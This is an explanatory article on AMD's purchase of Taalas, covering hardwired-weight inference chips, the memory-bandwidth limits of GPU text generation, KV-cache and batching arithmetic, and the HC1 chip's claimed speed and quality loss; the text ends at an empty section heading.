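# AMD's plan to combine Taalas's hardwired AI chips with Instinct GPUs for inference

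## What AMD bought, and why GPUs generate text slowly

Taalas is a Toronto company that designs chips for running a single AI model. AMD, an American processor maker, agreed to buy it on 6 August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. The deal concerns inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Data centres mostly do this work on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU can run almost any AI model because the numbers that define the model sit in rewritable memory, and an operator can load a different set at any time. Taalas instead builds those numbers into the chip's circuits during manufacturing. Such a hardwired chip runs its own model very fast, but SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) points out that a new model needs a new chip.

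Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in 2023. All three had worked at AMD and had held senior posts at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company that started in Toronto. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, co-founded Tenstorrent and was at various times its chief executive, chief technology officer and president. Lejla Bajic is chief operating officer of Taalas, and Ignjatovic is chief technology officer (Scott, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*). Taalas came out of secrecy in 2024 with $50 million from investors and raised another $169 million in February 2026, for a total of about $219 million, according to SiliconANGLE. The team now joins the AMD group under Vamsi Boppana, the senior vice president in charge of AI. AMD already had a presence in the Toronto area through its 2006 purchase of the graphics chipmaker ATI Technologies, of Markham, and a 2025 deal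 for the team behind Untether AI, a Toronto startup that also designed inference chips.

AMD disclosed no price in August. In November, its quarterly report valued the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24. Up to about $1.4 billion of that depends on certain conditions. AMD pays the remaining $1.5 billion or so in any case, and that amount alone is about seven times what investors had put into Taalas. In 2024, AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems for a larger sum, $4.9 billion, and the model developer Silo AI for $665 million, as *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026) noted.

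### What AMD has announced

When AMD (2026) announced the agreement, it said it planned to "integrate the technology into its accelerator roadmap" and to "develop system-level solutions with AMD Instinct GPUs". An accelerator is a chip that takes over AI arithmetic from a computer's ordinary processor, and Instinct is AMD's line of data-centre GPUs. AMD has not defined "system-level", but the term suggests machines that AMD would sell with both technologies inside. AMD lists the anticipated benefits of the purchase among its forward-looking statements, the category in American securities law for predictions that may not come true.

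AMD's wording leaves open what it will build. The company refers to Taalas's "technology" but never to a particular Taalas chip. It says the technology optimizes the flow of data during inference and reduces compute and memory bottlenecks, but it doesn't mention weights built into circuits. Only Bajic comes close, in a remark about building the hardware around the model. A hardwired chip beside a GPU would fit both plans, but on a literal reading, so would a more conventional accelerator that used some of Taalas's design methods.

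AMD has not named a product, release date or customer, or said whether Taalas's own chips will stay on sale. It also has not explained how a Taalas chip would connect to a GPU. The options range from putting both chips in one package, millimetres apart, to linking separate servers with a network cable. Of these unknowns, the connection matters most for the engineering because it determines how much data the two chips can exchange for each word of an answer.

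AMD wrote that Taalas's technology will "complement" a platform that includes Instinct GPUs, EPYC server processors, ROCm software and Helios, AMD's rack-scale system (a cabinet of processors, networking and cooling designed and sold as one machine). SiliconANGLE went further, reporting that AMD wants Taalas chips "wired into the Helios racks". That is the outlet's inference. It is plausible because AMD sells whole racks, but AMD has not announced a Helios rack with Taalas chips in it.

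AMD completed the purchase in November without settling any of this. Boppana said on the day, as 박 reported, that inference is changing quickly and that customers need a range of hardware suited to their own workloads. AMD otherwise repeated its August plan. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) said it was still unknown how AMD would combine the technology with the rest of its catalogue. On 23 November, Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) repeated the price and the general aim of faster inference within the Instinct family.

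At a product launch in July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that no single chip suits every job and predicted that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models. That month AMD also agreed with Cerebras, which makes very large inference chips, to build Cerebras hardware into AMD systems before the end of 2026. 권 reported both. Su's forecast makes it unlikely that AMD sees hardwired chips as a replacement for Instinct. The Cerebras agreement means that Taalas will not be the only specialised hardware in AMD's range. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, had already licensed inference technology from the startup Groq in December 2025.

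Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests another motive for the purchase, based on the software agents for chip design that AMD, Synopsys and Microsoft presented ten days before the deal. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in about two months. If automated design tools make that step faster or cheaper, a method for making one-model chips becomes more valuable. AMD has not given this analyst's argument as a reason for the deal.

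### How a language model produces an answer

The memory bottleneck in AMD's announcement comes from how language models generate text, and most of the case for a hardwired chip depends on that bottleneck.

Running a language model takes a very long series of multiplications and additions. The model multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every request. Taalas built its test chip, HC1, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, which has about 8 billion weights arranged in 32 layers. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To process one token, the chip uses nearly every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, which adds up to about 16 billion operations.

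A pass through all 32 layers produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one of the higher-scoring tokens, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Each pass depends on the token from the previous one, so they have to run in order, even with more hardware.

The chip can process the prompt all at once, because it has every token when the request arrives and can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them. Engineers call this stage prefill. In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Users notice prefill as the pause before the first word appears, and decode as the speed at which the rest of the answer follows.

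Both stages use the KV cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value". A new token consults all the earlier ones by comparing itself with their keys and then blending their values in proportion to how well they match. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the chip stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache, and the model rereads it for each new token. For Llama 3.1 8B the size is easy to work out. Each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, each with 128 numbers of 2 bytes, and there are 32 layers:

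2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 32 layers = 131,072 bytes per token

That is about 0.13 MB for every token of the conversation so far. An 8,000-token conversation, perhaps a dozen pages of text, takes up about 1 GB.

A GPU has two main places to store weights and the KV cache, SRAM and HBM. SRAM is fast rewritable memory on the processor chip. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold one bit, so it takes up a lot of silicon. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. It needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it is far denser, but data has to move from the stack to the processor before the processor can use it. Nvidia's H200, a GPU that many data centres use for inference, has 141 GB of HBM and about 50 MB of SRAM in its largest on-chip cache. Llama 3.1 8B, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, occupies about 16 GB, which fits easily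 in the HBM but is about 320 times the size of the cache.

The weights stay in HBM, and the GPU streams them into the processor on every pass. During decode, it overwrites the first layer's weights long before it reads the last layer's, so it has to transfer all of them again for the next token.

### The limit that memory sets

This traffic puts a hard ceiling on how quickly one person's answer can appear. If the chip must read a certain number of bytes for each token, it cannot produce tokens faster than its memory can deliver those bytes:

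tokens per second per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from its HBM. Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits requires reading about 16 GB per token, which limits generation to about 300 tokens per second. The true limit is nearer 320, because each pass needs only one row of the model's table of about 1 GB that turns incoming tokens into numbers. The KV cache lowers the limit as the conversation grows. Both corrections are small for short conversations.

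SiliconANGLE reports that HC1 served this model at close to 17,000 tokens per second, which Taalas put at 73 times the speed of an H200. That implies about 233 tokens per second for the H200. The figure comes from a competitor's comparison rather than a published benchmark, but it is believable if the H200 used 16-bit weights. It is a little under 80 percent of the simple ceiling, and a GPU always loses some time to gaps between operations and to memory that falls short of its rated speed. With 8-bit weights, the ceiling would be 600 tokens per second, and 233 would look like a poor result.

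The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the 16 billion operations for one token take about 0.016 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, about 200 times as long. A GPU serving a single user therefore leaves its arithmetic units idle for more than 99 percent of each decode step, and a processor with twice as many units and the same memory would be no faster.

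During prefill, by contrast, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip still reads the weights once, in 3.3 milliseconds, but it must carry out 16 trillion operations, which take at least 16 milliseconds. GPUs are designed for work limited by arithmetic, so the chip is well suited to prefill but badly suited to generating text, at least when it handles one request at a time.

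A speed of 233 tokens per second is more than enough for a person following a chatbot's answer, since an adult reads perhaps five or six tokens per second. It can be slow for a software agent, most of whose output nobody reads. An agent that plans, writes code, runs it and corrects it might generate 50,000 tokens before it shows its user anything. That takes about three and a half minutes at 233 tokens per second, and would take three seconds at HC1's claimed speed, if the small model could do the job at all. AMD has said that it expects demand from "more real-time, high-volume applications", without naming any. Larger models also have a lower maximum speed, since a model with ten times the weights has ten times as many bytes to read.

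### Why serving many users does not speed up any one of them

Operators rarely run a GPU for one user at a time, and instead group requests into a batch. The GPU fetches each layer's weights once and applies them to the current token of every conversation in the batch before moving on to the next layer. In a batch of 64 requests, a single 16 GB transfer of the weights produces one token for every user, whereas processing the requests separately would take 64 transfers.

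Batching uses the idle arithmetic units and multiplies the total output, but it doesn't speed up any one answer. Each user still gets one token per pass, and each pass still takes at least as long as reading the weights.

In fact everybody arrives a little later, because of the KV cache. The weights are the same for all users, but the KV cache records the text of a particular conversation. The chip has to read each user's cache separately, and only that user's token benefits from the reading. Write W for the bytes of weights, K for the bytes of one user's KV cache, b for the number of users in the batch and B for the memory bandwidth. Then one pass takes at least

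(W + b × K) ÷ B seconds.

Each user's speed is at most B ÷ (W + b × K), which falls as the batch grows. Total output is b times that. It rises with every added user but can never exceed B ÷ K, because with a very large batch the chip spends nearly all its time reading KV caches, and sharing the weights among more users saves almost no more time.

The ceilings below, in tokens per second, are for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200. They are calculated from the specifications and exclude all overhead, so a real system would be slower.

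| Users in the batch | Each user, 1,000-token conversations | Total, 1,000-token conversations | Each user, 8,000-token conversations | Total, 8,000-token conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 298 | 282 | 282 |
| 8 | 282 | 2,250 | 197 | 1,570 |
| 32 | 238 | 7,610 | 97 | 3,100 |
| 64 | 197 | 12,600 | 58 | 3,700 |

With short conversations, going from one user to a batch of 64 multiplies total generation speed by about 42 and slows each user by only a third. With 8,000-token conversations, the same step multiplies the total by only 13, and each user drops to about a fifth of the single-user speed. The 64 caches then take up 67 GB, four times the size of the model, and doubling the batch again would run out of memory before the total rose much. At about 131,000 tokens, the longest conversation Llama 3.1 supports, a single user's cache is larger than the weights, and that user's maximum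 speed falls to about 145 tokens per second even with nobody else on the chip.

Conversations can share part of their caches when they open with identical text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, because the keys and values for that text are identical. Serving software can store them once, and some software can also read them once for the whole batch. Everything after the shared opening is still cached separately for each conversation.

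GPU operators therefore have to trade response speed against cost per token. A GPU costs about the same per hour whether it serves one user or 64, so a large batch spreads that cost over far more output. The fastest responses require small batches, which leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, so users who want them will presumably have to pay more.

### Reading fewer bytes, or none

Engineers can raise this ceiling by increasing memory bandwidth or by reducing the bytes read per token. Quantization reduces the bytes by storing weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks to about 8 GB and its ceiling on the H200 doubles to 600 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the ceiling is about 1,200. The model's answers may get worse with fewer bits, and how much worse depends on the model and the quantization method.

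Some larger models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a selected part of the weights. To generate a token for a single user, the chip therefore reads far less than the whole model. Batching reduces this advantage because different users' tokens select different parts, so the chip ends up reading most of them.

Another approach, speculative decoding, can produce more than one token per pass of the large model. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the large model accepts three of them, it has produced at least three tokens while reading its weights once. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens.

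Splitting the model over several GPUs provides more bandwidth, because each GPU reads only its own share of the weights. Eight H200s have a combined bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second, which sets a ceiling of 2,400 tokens per second at 16 bits. They would not reach that ceiling, because the usual way of splitting a model requires the GPUs to combine partial results twice in every layer, or 64 times per token for Llama 3.1 8B. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, a reasonable allowance for a fast link, the exchanges would add 0.64 milliseconds to the 0.42 milliseconds spent reading memory. The speed would then be about 940 tokens per second, roughly three times the ceiling of a single GPU with eight times the hardware.

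Designers can also keep the weights in SRAM, which the processor can read many times faster than HBM, but SRAM takes up a lot of chip area. An SRAM cell in TSMC's 5-nanometre process covers about 0.021 square micrometres, so the 128 billion bits of Llama 3.1 8B would need nearly 2,700 square millimetres for the cells alone. That is more than three times the area of the largest chip that standard lithography can print in one piece, and it doesn't include the circuits that do the arithmetic. Designers who use SRAM therefore have to spread even a small model over several chips, build one enormous chip, or reduce the number of bits.

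Taalas builds the weights into the chip's circuits, so they no longer have to be transferred. This removes W from the formula, along with the power a GPU spends on moving those bytes. According to 박, Taalas aims to improve both speed and efficiency by reducing data movement. A machine that read 16 GB of weights for each token would need 272 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to produce 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is the bandwidth of about 57 H200s, or 14 if the weights were stored in 4 bits. The KV cache, however, remains. It differs for every conversation and grows with every token, so it cannot be built into the circuits. Even a hardwired chip needs rewritable memory for the cache and must read it fast enough to keep up with the intended generation speed.

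## How Taalas builds a model's weights into a chip

Taalas puts permanent and rewritable memory on the same chip. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, described the design in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. The permanent memory, a "mask ROM recall fabric", holds the weights, while the rewritable "SRAM recall fabric" holds the KV cache and any small adjustments to the model. The chip has no HBM.

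In mask ROM (read-only memory), the factory sets the contents while making the chip. The name comes from photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of a circuit. MSOE's *ROM* (2021), a set of lecture slides, describes the ordinary version. Each bit has one transistor between a word line, the wire that switches the transistor on, and a bit line, the wire that carries the result away. The factory permanently sets the bit to 1 or 0 by either connecting the transistor to the bit line with a via, a tiny vertical piece of metal, or leaving the connection out.

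According to Taalas' *Products* page, TSMC makes HC1 in a 6-nanometre process, and the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. That is close to the largest area that standard lithography can print in one piece. The chip holds the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic told The Next Platform that one card draws about 200 watts and that a server with ten cards and two ordinary processors draws 2,500 watts.

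Dividing the area by the number of weights gives about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, including all the arithmetic circuits and the SRAM. In TSMC's closely related 7-nanometre process, the SRAM cells for a single 4-bit weight would take up slightly more than that, even without any arithmetic circuits. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims storage as dense as DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. The chip as a whole stores only 30 to 60 million bits of weights per square millimetre, while a current DRAM chip stores 200 million or more. The claim could still hold for the ROM arrays alone, but Taalas has not published their area.

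### One token's path through HC1

Taalas keeps the chip's layout secret, but the structure of Llama 3.1 8B is public and dictates the order of the work.

A token reaches the chip as a number from 0 to 128,255, its position in the model's vocabulary. The chip looks up the 4,096 numbers that represent this token. Each layer of the model changes these numbers, called activations, and passes them on.

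The first layer multiplies the activations by three matrices, or tables of weights, to produce the token's key, its value and a "query". The query matrix has 4,096 outputs, and each output has its own weight for every input:

output j = w(j,1) × x(1) + w(j,2) × x(2) + … + w(j,4096) × x(4096)

This matrix alone contains 16.8 million weights, all fixed in the ROM fabric. The activations travel to the weights, and nearby circuits add up the products.

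Next, the chip writes the new key and value into SRAM, compares the query with all the stored keys and blends the stored values. These steps multiply numbers that all come from the conversation, so they don't use the ROM. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), a paper on an open-source tool for designing hardwired chips, assigns this work to digital circuits that contain no weights. Pai writes that the KV cache can't be built into the chip's masks, however much area is available.

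A fourth fixed matrix turns the blended values into another 4,096 numbers. The layer ends with three larger matrices, which expand the activations to 14,336 numbers and then shrink them again. These three contain about four-fifths of the layer's 218 million weights. The result then passes through the second layer, whose weights are stored elsewhere in the ROM, and so on through the thirty-second. One last matrix produces the scores used to pick the next token.

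The blog post *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip* (2026) describes activations as signals that run along wires from one layer's circuits to the next, with small registers in between. The blogger inferred this from public statements, but the inference is reasonable for a chip where each layer has its own place.

At 17,000 tokens per second, a token passes through all the layers in about 59 microseconds, or 1.8 microseconds per layer. If each layer has its own circuits, a single conversation uses only one layer's circuits at a time, and the others could process tokens from other conversations. Taalas's specification does not include the number of users one chip can serve.

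Each weight is a physical connection on the chip, close to the circuits that use it, so no weight crosses the chip's edge. The chip still has to sense every weight once per token, as Pai notes, but the signal travels only a very short distance. Only token numbers have to go in and out. Each needs 17 bits, so even at full speed they amount to about 36 kilobytes per second in each direction.

### Multiplying with one transistor

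Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor in the ROM fabric stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication. He said the method is "fully digital" and declined to explain it further. Some experimental chips instead multiply with analogue currents, which save space but introduce small errors.

A conventional digital circuit that multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number needs several hundred transistors. HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting those in the SRAM and the rest of the chip. It therefore cannot contain a conventional multiplier for every weight, and Taalas must either share multipliers among many weights or avoid most of the multiplications.

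Pai's own design uses wiring in place of multiplication in the simple case of models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The factory connects each transistor to a positive line, a negative line or neither, and the chip then adds the input, subtracts it or skips it. Pai has prepared test chips for manufacture and expects them in 2027. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that also encodes weights in the layout of metal wires, and reports a 15-fold gain in density from doing so. Neither design shows how Taalas's circuit works, but both make the general idea more believable.

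Taalas's patent applications suggest how the company may have extended this to 4 bits. The Next Platform counted 14 filings under Bajic's name. One of them, *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding*, appeared in July 2025, according to Trea's patent listing *Lejla Bajic*. Its abstract describes multiplier circuits that produce a set of outputs, memory cells that store addresses corresponding to weight values, and a selection circuit that picks the right output.

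A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the chip probably computes all 16 possible products once for each incoming activation and puts them on 16 lines. If the activation is 3 and the allowed weights run from −8 to 7, the lines carry −24, −21, −18 and so on up to 21. For a weight of 5, the factory would connect that weight's transistor to the line that carries 15. The choice of one line out of 16 records the weight's 4 bits, and that line already carries the product.

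Each activation has 14,336 weights in the matrix that expands 4,096 activations to 14,336 numbers. Instead of doing a separate multiplication for each weight, the chip would do 16 per activation and reuse the results. With 8-bit weights, it would need 256 products and 256 lines, which would explain why Taalas uses so few bits.

This account is an interpretation of the patents, because Taalas has not disclosed the circuit, and it leaves some engineering unexplained. A transistor passes one signal at a time, so a product a dozen bits long would have to pass through one bit at a time, or the transistor would pass only a marker that identifies the product.

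The chip also has to add the products, which no single transistor can do. A model with 8 billion weights requires about 8 billion additions per token, but many weights can share an adder across different clock cycles. Assuming HC1 runs at a billion clock cycles per second, each layer has about 1,800 cycles for its 218 million additions and needs roughly 120,000 adders. At around 1,200 transistors per adder, all 32 layers together would use fewer than 5 billion transistors. Bajic's claim is therefore credible if it covers storage and multiplication but not addition.

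Pai bases a different interpretation of Taalas's circuit on a filing about the memory itself, whose description matches another Taalas application, *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections*. Each cell has one transistor, and a via determines which bit line it connects to. Neighbouring cells share connections to save space. The filing's description ends at the sense amplifier, which turns a weak signal on the bit line into a clean 0 or 1. Pai concludes that Taalas reads the weight out as ordinary bits and then multiplies in separate logic.

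Both interpretations could be partly right. The chip might read an address from ROM as ordinary bits and use it to select one of the 16 finished products. A 4-bit address would then take four ordinary cells, or one cell with several distinguishable signal levels. Trea lists a Taalas application for a "multibit" ROM with several reference levels, so the company has at least considered the single-cell design. The transistor count is consistent with either design, since one transistor per weight would use 8 billion of the 53 billion and four per weight would use 32 billion. The weights stay on the chip in both cases, but the choice affects how many weights Taalas can fit on a later chip.

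### Why HC1 has 3-bit and 6-bit weights

According to Bajic's essay, HC1 uses a custom 3-bit "base data type" and combines 3-bit with 6-bit weights, which lowers answer quality somewhat. This does not match the 4-bit claim. Taalas started the design before the industry had standard formats for such low-precision numbers. Its second generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers.

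Bajic may have had HC2 in mind in the interview, or the cell's maximum capacity. A cell that can select one of 16 lines can also select one of 8, which is enough for a 3-bit weight. A 6-bit weight would need 64 lines, but designers could split it between two 3-bit cells:

weight × activation = 8 × (upper three bits × activation) + (lower three bits × activation)

Multiplying by 8 in binary only moves the digits three places, so the longer weight would need one extra cell and one extra addition. The phrase "base data type" suggests a design like this, though Taalas has not confirmed it. Engineers who mix precisions usually give the extra bits to the parts of a model where rounding reduces accuracy most.

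Moving to floating point need not complicate the cells. The values in the usual 4-bit format (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives) are unevenly spaced, but this doesn't affect the selection if the chip computes the products beforehand and then selects one.

### The space left for conversations

SRAM limits HC1 more than ROM does. Taalas does not list the chip's SRAM capacity, but the transistor count sets an upper limit. If the weights use at least 8 billion transistors, at most 45 billion remain. At six transistors per bit, these could hold no more than 0.94 GB, even if none were used for arithmetic.

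At 0.13 MB per token, that would hold about 7,000 tokens of conversation, or 14,000 if the chip stored keys and values in 8 bits instead of 16. All the conversations on the chip would share this space, and the real capacity must be much smaller. The longest conversation that Llama 3.1 supports would need 17 GB at 16 bits.

Taalas ran its speed test with about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. The KV cache for one such conversation occupies 0.26 GB at 16 bits and would take nearly 13 billion transistors, a quarter of the chip's total. A legal contract or a long coding session would not fit. Bajic says operators can configure the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account, but they can only divide up the chip's existing SRAM.

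Designs with rewritable weights have the same difficulty. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip from the startup Exstill, a potential competitor to Taalas, that keeps both weights and KV cache on a 575-square-millimetre die. With Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a fifth the size of the model in HC1, the chip has room for one conversation of 16,000 tokens. With a model redesigned together with the chip, it has room for twelve such conversations at the same measured quality. The chip has not been manufactured, but the comparison suggests that Taalas could gain a lot by choosing models with small KV caches.

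### What an operator can still change

The SRAM also holds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the fixed model. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model computes W × x, with W a matrix of weights and x the activations, the adapted model computes

W × x + B × (A × x)

W stays in ROM, while A and B are narrow matrices in SRAM. With a rank of 16, A reduces the 4,096 activations to 16 numbers and B expands them again. For the query matrix, A and B together have 131,072 weights, under 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. One of the applications on Trea's list is titled *Computing Architecture with Model Core and Fine-Tuning Portion*, which fits this division.

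Adapters of rank 16 on every matrix in all 32 layers would add about 42 million weights. At 16 bits each, these would occupy 84 MB of SRAM, as much as 640 tokens of conversation. An operator who wanted a separate adapter for each customer would have to keep most of the adapters off the chip and load them when needed.

An adapter can give the model a consistent tone, teach it an output format or make it better at a narrow task. Its correction has to pass through 16 numbers, so it is much less suited to adding a lot of knowledge. Operators can also change the prompt, supply documents with it and adjust how the software picks each token. They cannot change the base weights, the number of layers, the vocabulary or the number of bits per weight. Operators can try to counter a serious fault in the model with an adapter or a filter, but the faulty weights remain. To replace them, Taalas has to make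 new chips, which means changing only two metal layers of the design.

Exstill fixes the model's structure in circuits but leaves its weights rewritable. Manohararajah and Thangarasa can therefore adapt the chip to a new task with "a training run rather than a new chip", provided the new model has the same structure. Keeping the weights rewritable reduces how many the chip can hold. Their first design holds 1.7 billion weights at 8 bits, while HC1, which has a die about 40 percent larger and uses an older process, holds 8 billion at 3 or 6 bits.

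### HC2 and models that need many chips

Taalas plans to fit up to 20 billion weights on each second-generation chip, but has released few other details.

| | HC1 | HC2, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per chip | 8 billion | up to 20 billion |
| Weight format | custom 3-bit and 6-bit | standard 4-bit floating point |
| Intended model | Llama 3.1 8B | a frontier model across several chips |
| Process and area | TSMC 6 nm, 815 mm² | not published |
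| Power per card | about 200 W | not published |

Larger models have to be spread over several chips. DeepSeek R1, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At 20 billion weights per HC2 chip, it needs at least 34 chips, close to The Next Platform's guess of about 35 cards. It would need 84 chips of HC1's capacity. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 HC2 chips, although Kharya said that even models with trillions of weights would take "few tens of chips". The largest open model that Manohararajah and Thangarasa used to test their designs has 2.8 trillion weights and would need 140 HC2 chips.

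The figure of 34 also assumes that designers fill every chip completely. Most of DeepSeek R1's weights are in 58 layers of about 11.5 billion weights each. A 20-billion-weight chip can hold one of these layers and part of another. Taalas would need 58 chips to avoid splitting layers between them.

Taalas intends to connect the cards through PCI Express, the standard slot connection in servers, and to give each card a consecutive part of the model. DeepSeek R1 passes 7,168 activations from layer to layer, or about 14 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, which a fast PCI Express slot can transfer in a fraction of a microsecond. The delay in starting each transfer matters more. If every hop took 2 microseconds, the 33 hops between 34 chips would add 66 microseconds per token and limit a single user to about 15,000 tokens per second, even if the chips' arithmetic took no time.

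DeepSeek R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token. Two HC2 chips could hold more than that, but Taalas has to manufacture all 34 chips. On GPUs, the idle experts are stored in HBM, which costs less per bit than processor silicon. Three H200s have enough HBM for the whole model at 4 bits, and they can later load a different model. In an online discussion opened by beAroundHere, one commenter argued that a mixture of experts pairs a large memory with very little active arithmetic, and that beyond some point a chip made in a specialised memory process would work better than mask ROM.

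The size of this penalty depends on the circuit design, which Taalas has not disclosed. If many weights share the same adders, an idle expert wastes little more than its ROM cells. Serving many users at once also reduces the penalty, because their tokens use different experts and so keep more of the chip active. Still, a model that uses all its weights for every token makes fuller use of a hardwired chip, but most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts, which do not.

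It is unclear whether Taalas has built anything after the first HC1. In his February 2026 launch essay, Bajic expected a second HC1 model, a "mid-sized reasoning LLM", to be in the laboratory by spring and a frontier model to be on HC2 in winter. The Next Platform reported that a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 would be on a single chip by summer, but that is hard to reconcile with HC1's capacity, and Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size. In August, 권 wrote that Taalas had developed a chip for the small Llama model and was still preparing products for larger ones. 박's November article on the completed purchase mentioned neither HC2 nor a second HC1 model. The winter date for HC2 has not yet passed, and AMD has not said whether it will keep to Taalas's schedule.

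## What the HC1 has been measured to do

The HC1's main result is 16,960 tokens per second for one user running Llama 3.1 8B, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. Taalas, which rounds the speed to 17,000, published the result in February 2026 in a chart with five competing systems. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, gives the figures as numbers.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | HC1's lead | Who measured it |
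|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | – | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | 8.6 times | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 932 | 18 times | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 594 | 29 times | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | 48 times | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | 74 times | Nvidia |

These figures come from three testers. Taalas ran HC1 in its own laboratory and also tested the B200, the GPU generation after the H200. It labels the H200 figure an Nvidia baseline, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* takes to mean Nvidia's own data. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, sends requests to commercial services, so its results for Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq may reflect systems that were busy with other customers. Its results also change a little over time; heise online quoted 1,936, 916 and 609 from the same firm. These differences in testing could not account for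 a gap of more than eight times.

The GPUs were probably at a disadvantage because they seem to have used 16-bit weights, whereas HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, which limits it to 500 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and about 2,000 with 4-bit weights. Its result of 353 tokens per second suggests 16-bit weights. At that speed, each token takes 2.8 milliseconds, including 2 to read the weights. If the other 0.8 milliseconds stayed the same, 4-bit weights would bring the B200 to about 750 tokens per second and cut HC1's lead from 48 times to 23.

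Outsiders can try HC1 through a public chatbot. Heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software, a hardware news site, reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions and nearly 20,000 on "what is 2+2?". Its tester also asked for a 100-page book and got an outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) says he did not post a video because the answer appeared so fast that it would have looked like a screenshot. CNX Software's speeds come from the chatbot's own counter, so they are weaker evidence than an independent benchmark, but they agree well with the laboratory result.

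### Answer quality and conversation length

Taalas has not published scores showing how much quality the HC1 loses to quantization. *Taalas HC1*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup by a contractor who worked on evaluation and quantization for the company, says that quantization "clearly impacts model quality". The writer considers this the easy part to fix in later chips.

In November 2026, Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimated the loss using only the text that Taalas's service returns. They measured it in bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Calculating this normally requires the probability the model gives each token, which the service doesn't provide. They therefore asked the service to continue the openings of public documents, then ran its answers through the original 16-bit Llama and 35 quantized versions whose scores they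 already knew. They inferred the service's score from how often its choice of token differed from the original's.

By this estimate, HC1's model needs 14.6 percent more bits per byte than the original, with a 95 percent interval of 12.5 to 16.9 percent. On documents of about 4,000 tokens, it needs 0.62 bits per byte instead of 0.54. Manohararajah and Thangarasa equate this with the quality of a model of about 1.7 billion weights, roughly a fifth of HC1's 8 billion. The estimate is indirect and comes from a would-be competitor, and a model's score at predicting text does not show exactly how well it will answer questions. But it is the only published figure for the loss of quality, and it is consistent with the contractor's remark.

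If the estimate is right, it would be fairer to compare HC1 with a GPU running a smaller model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an Nvidia B300, which is newer than the B200, at 445 tokens per second for a single user with Qwen3-1.7B. HC1 is still 38 times as fast, although the B300 was handling conversations of 16,000 tokens. The B300 was slow for such a small model mainly because of software overhead, which took up most of the 2.15 milliseconds per token. They estimate that hand-tuned software would cut the GPU's disadvantage by about half.

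HC1 could not have run that test, because Taalas's service accepts at most 6,144 tokens, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. That is about nine pages of text, less than 5 percent of what Llama 3.1 supports. The limit is consistent with the chip's small memory. At 16 bits per value, the KV cache for 6,144 tokens would take about 39 billion of HC1's 53 billion transistors, leaving little room for weights and arithmetic, so Taalas probably stores the cache at 8 bits or fewer.

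### One user's speed and a server's total output

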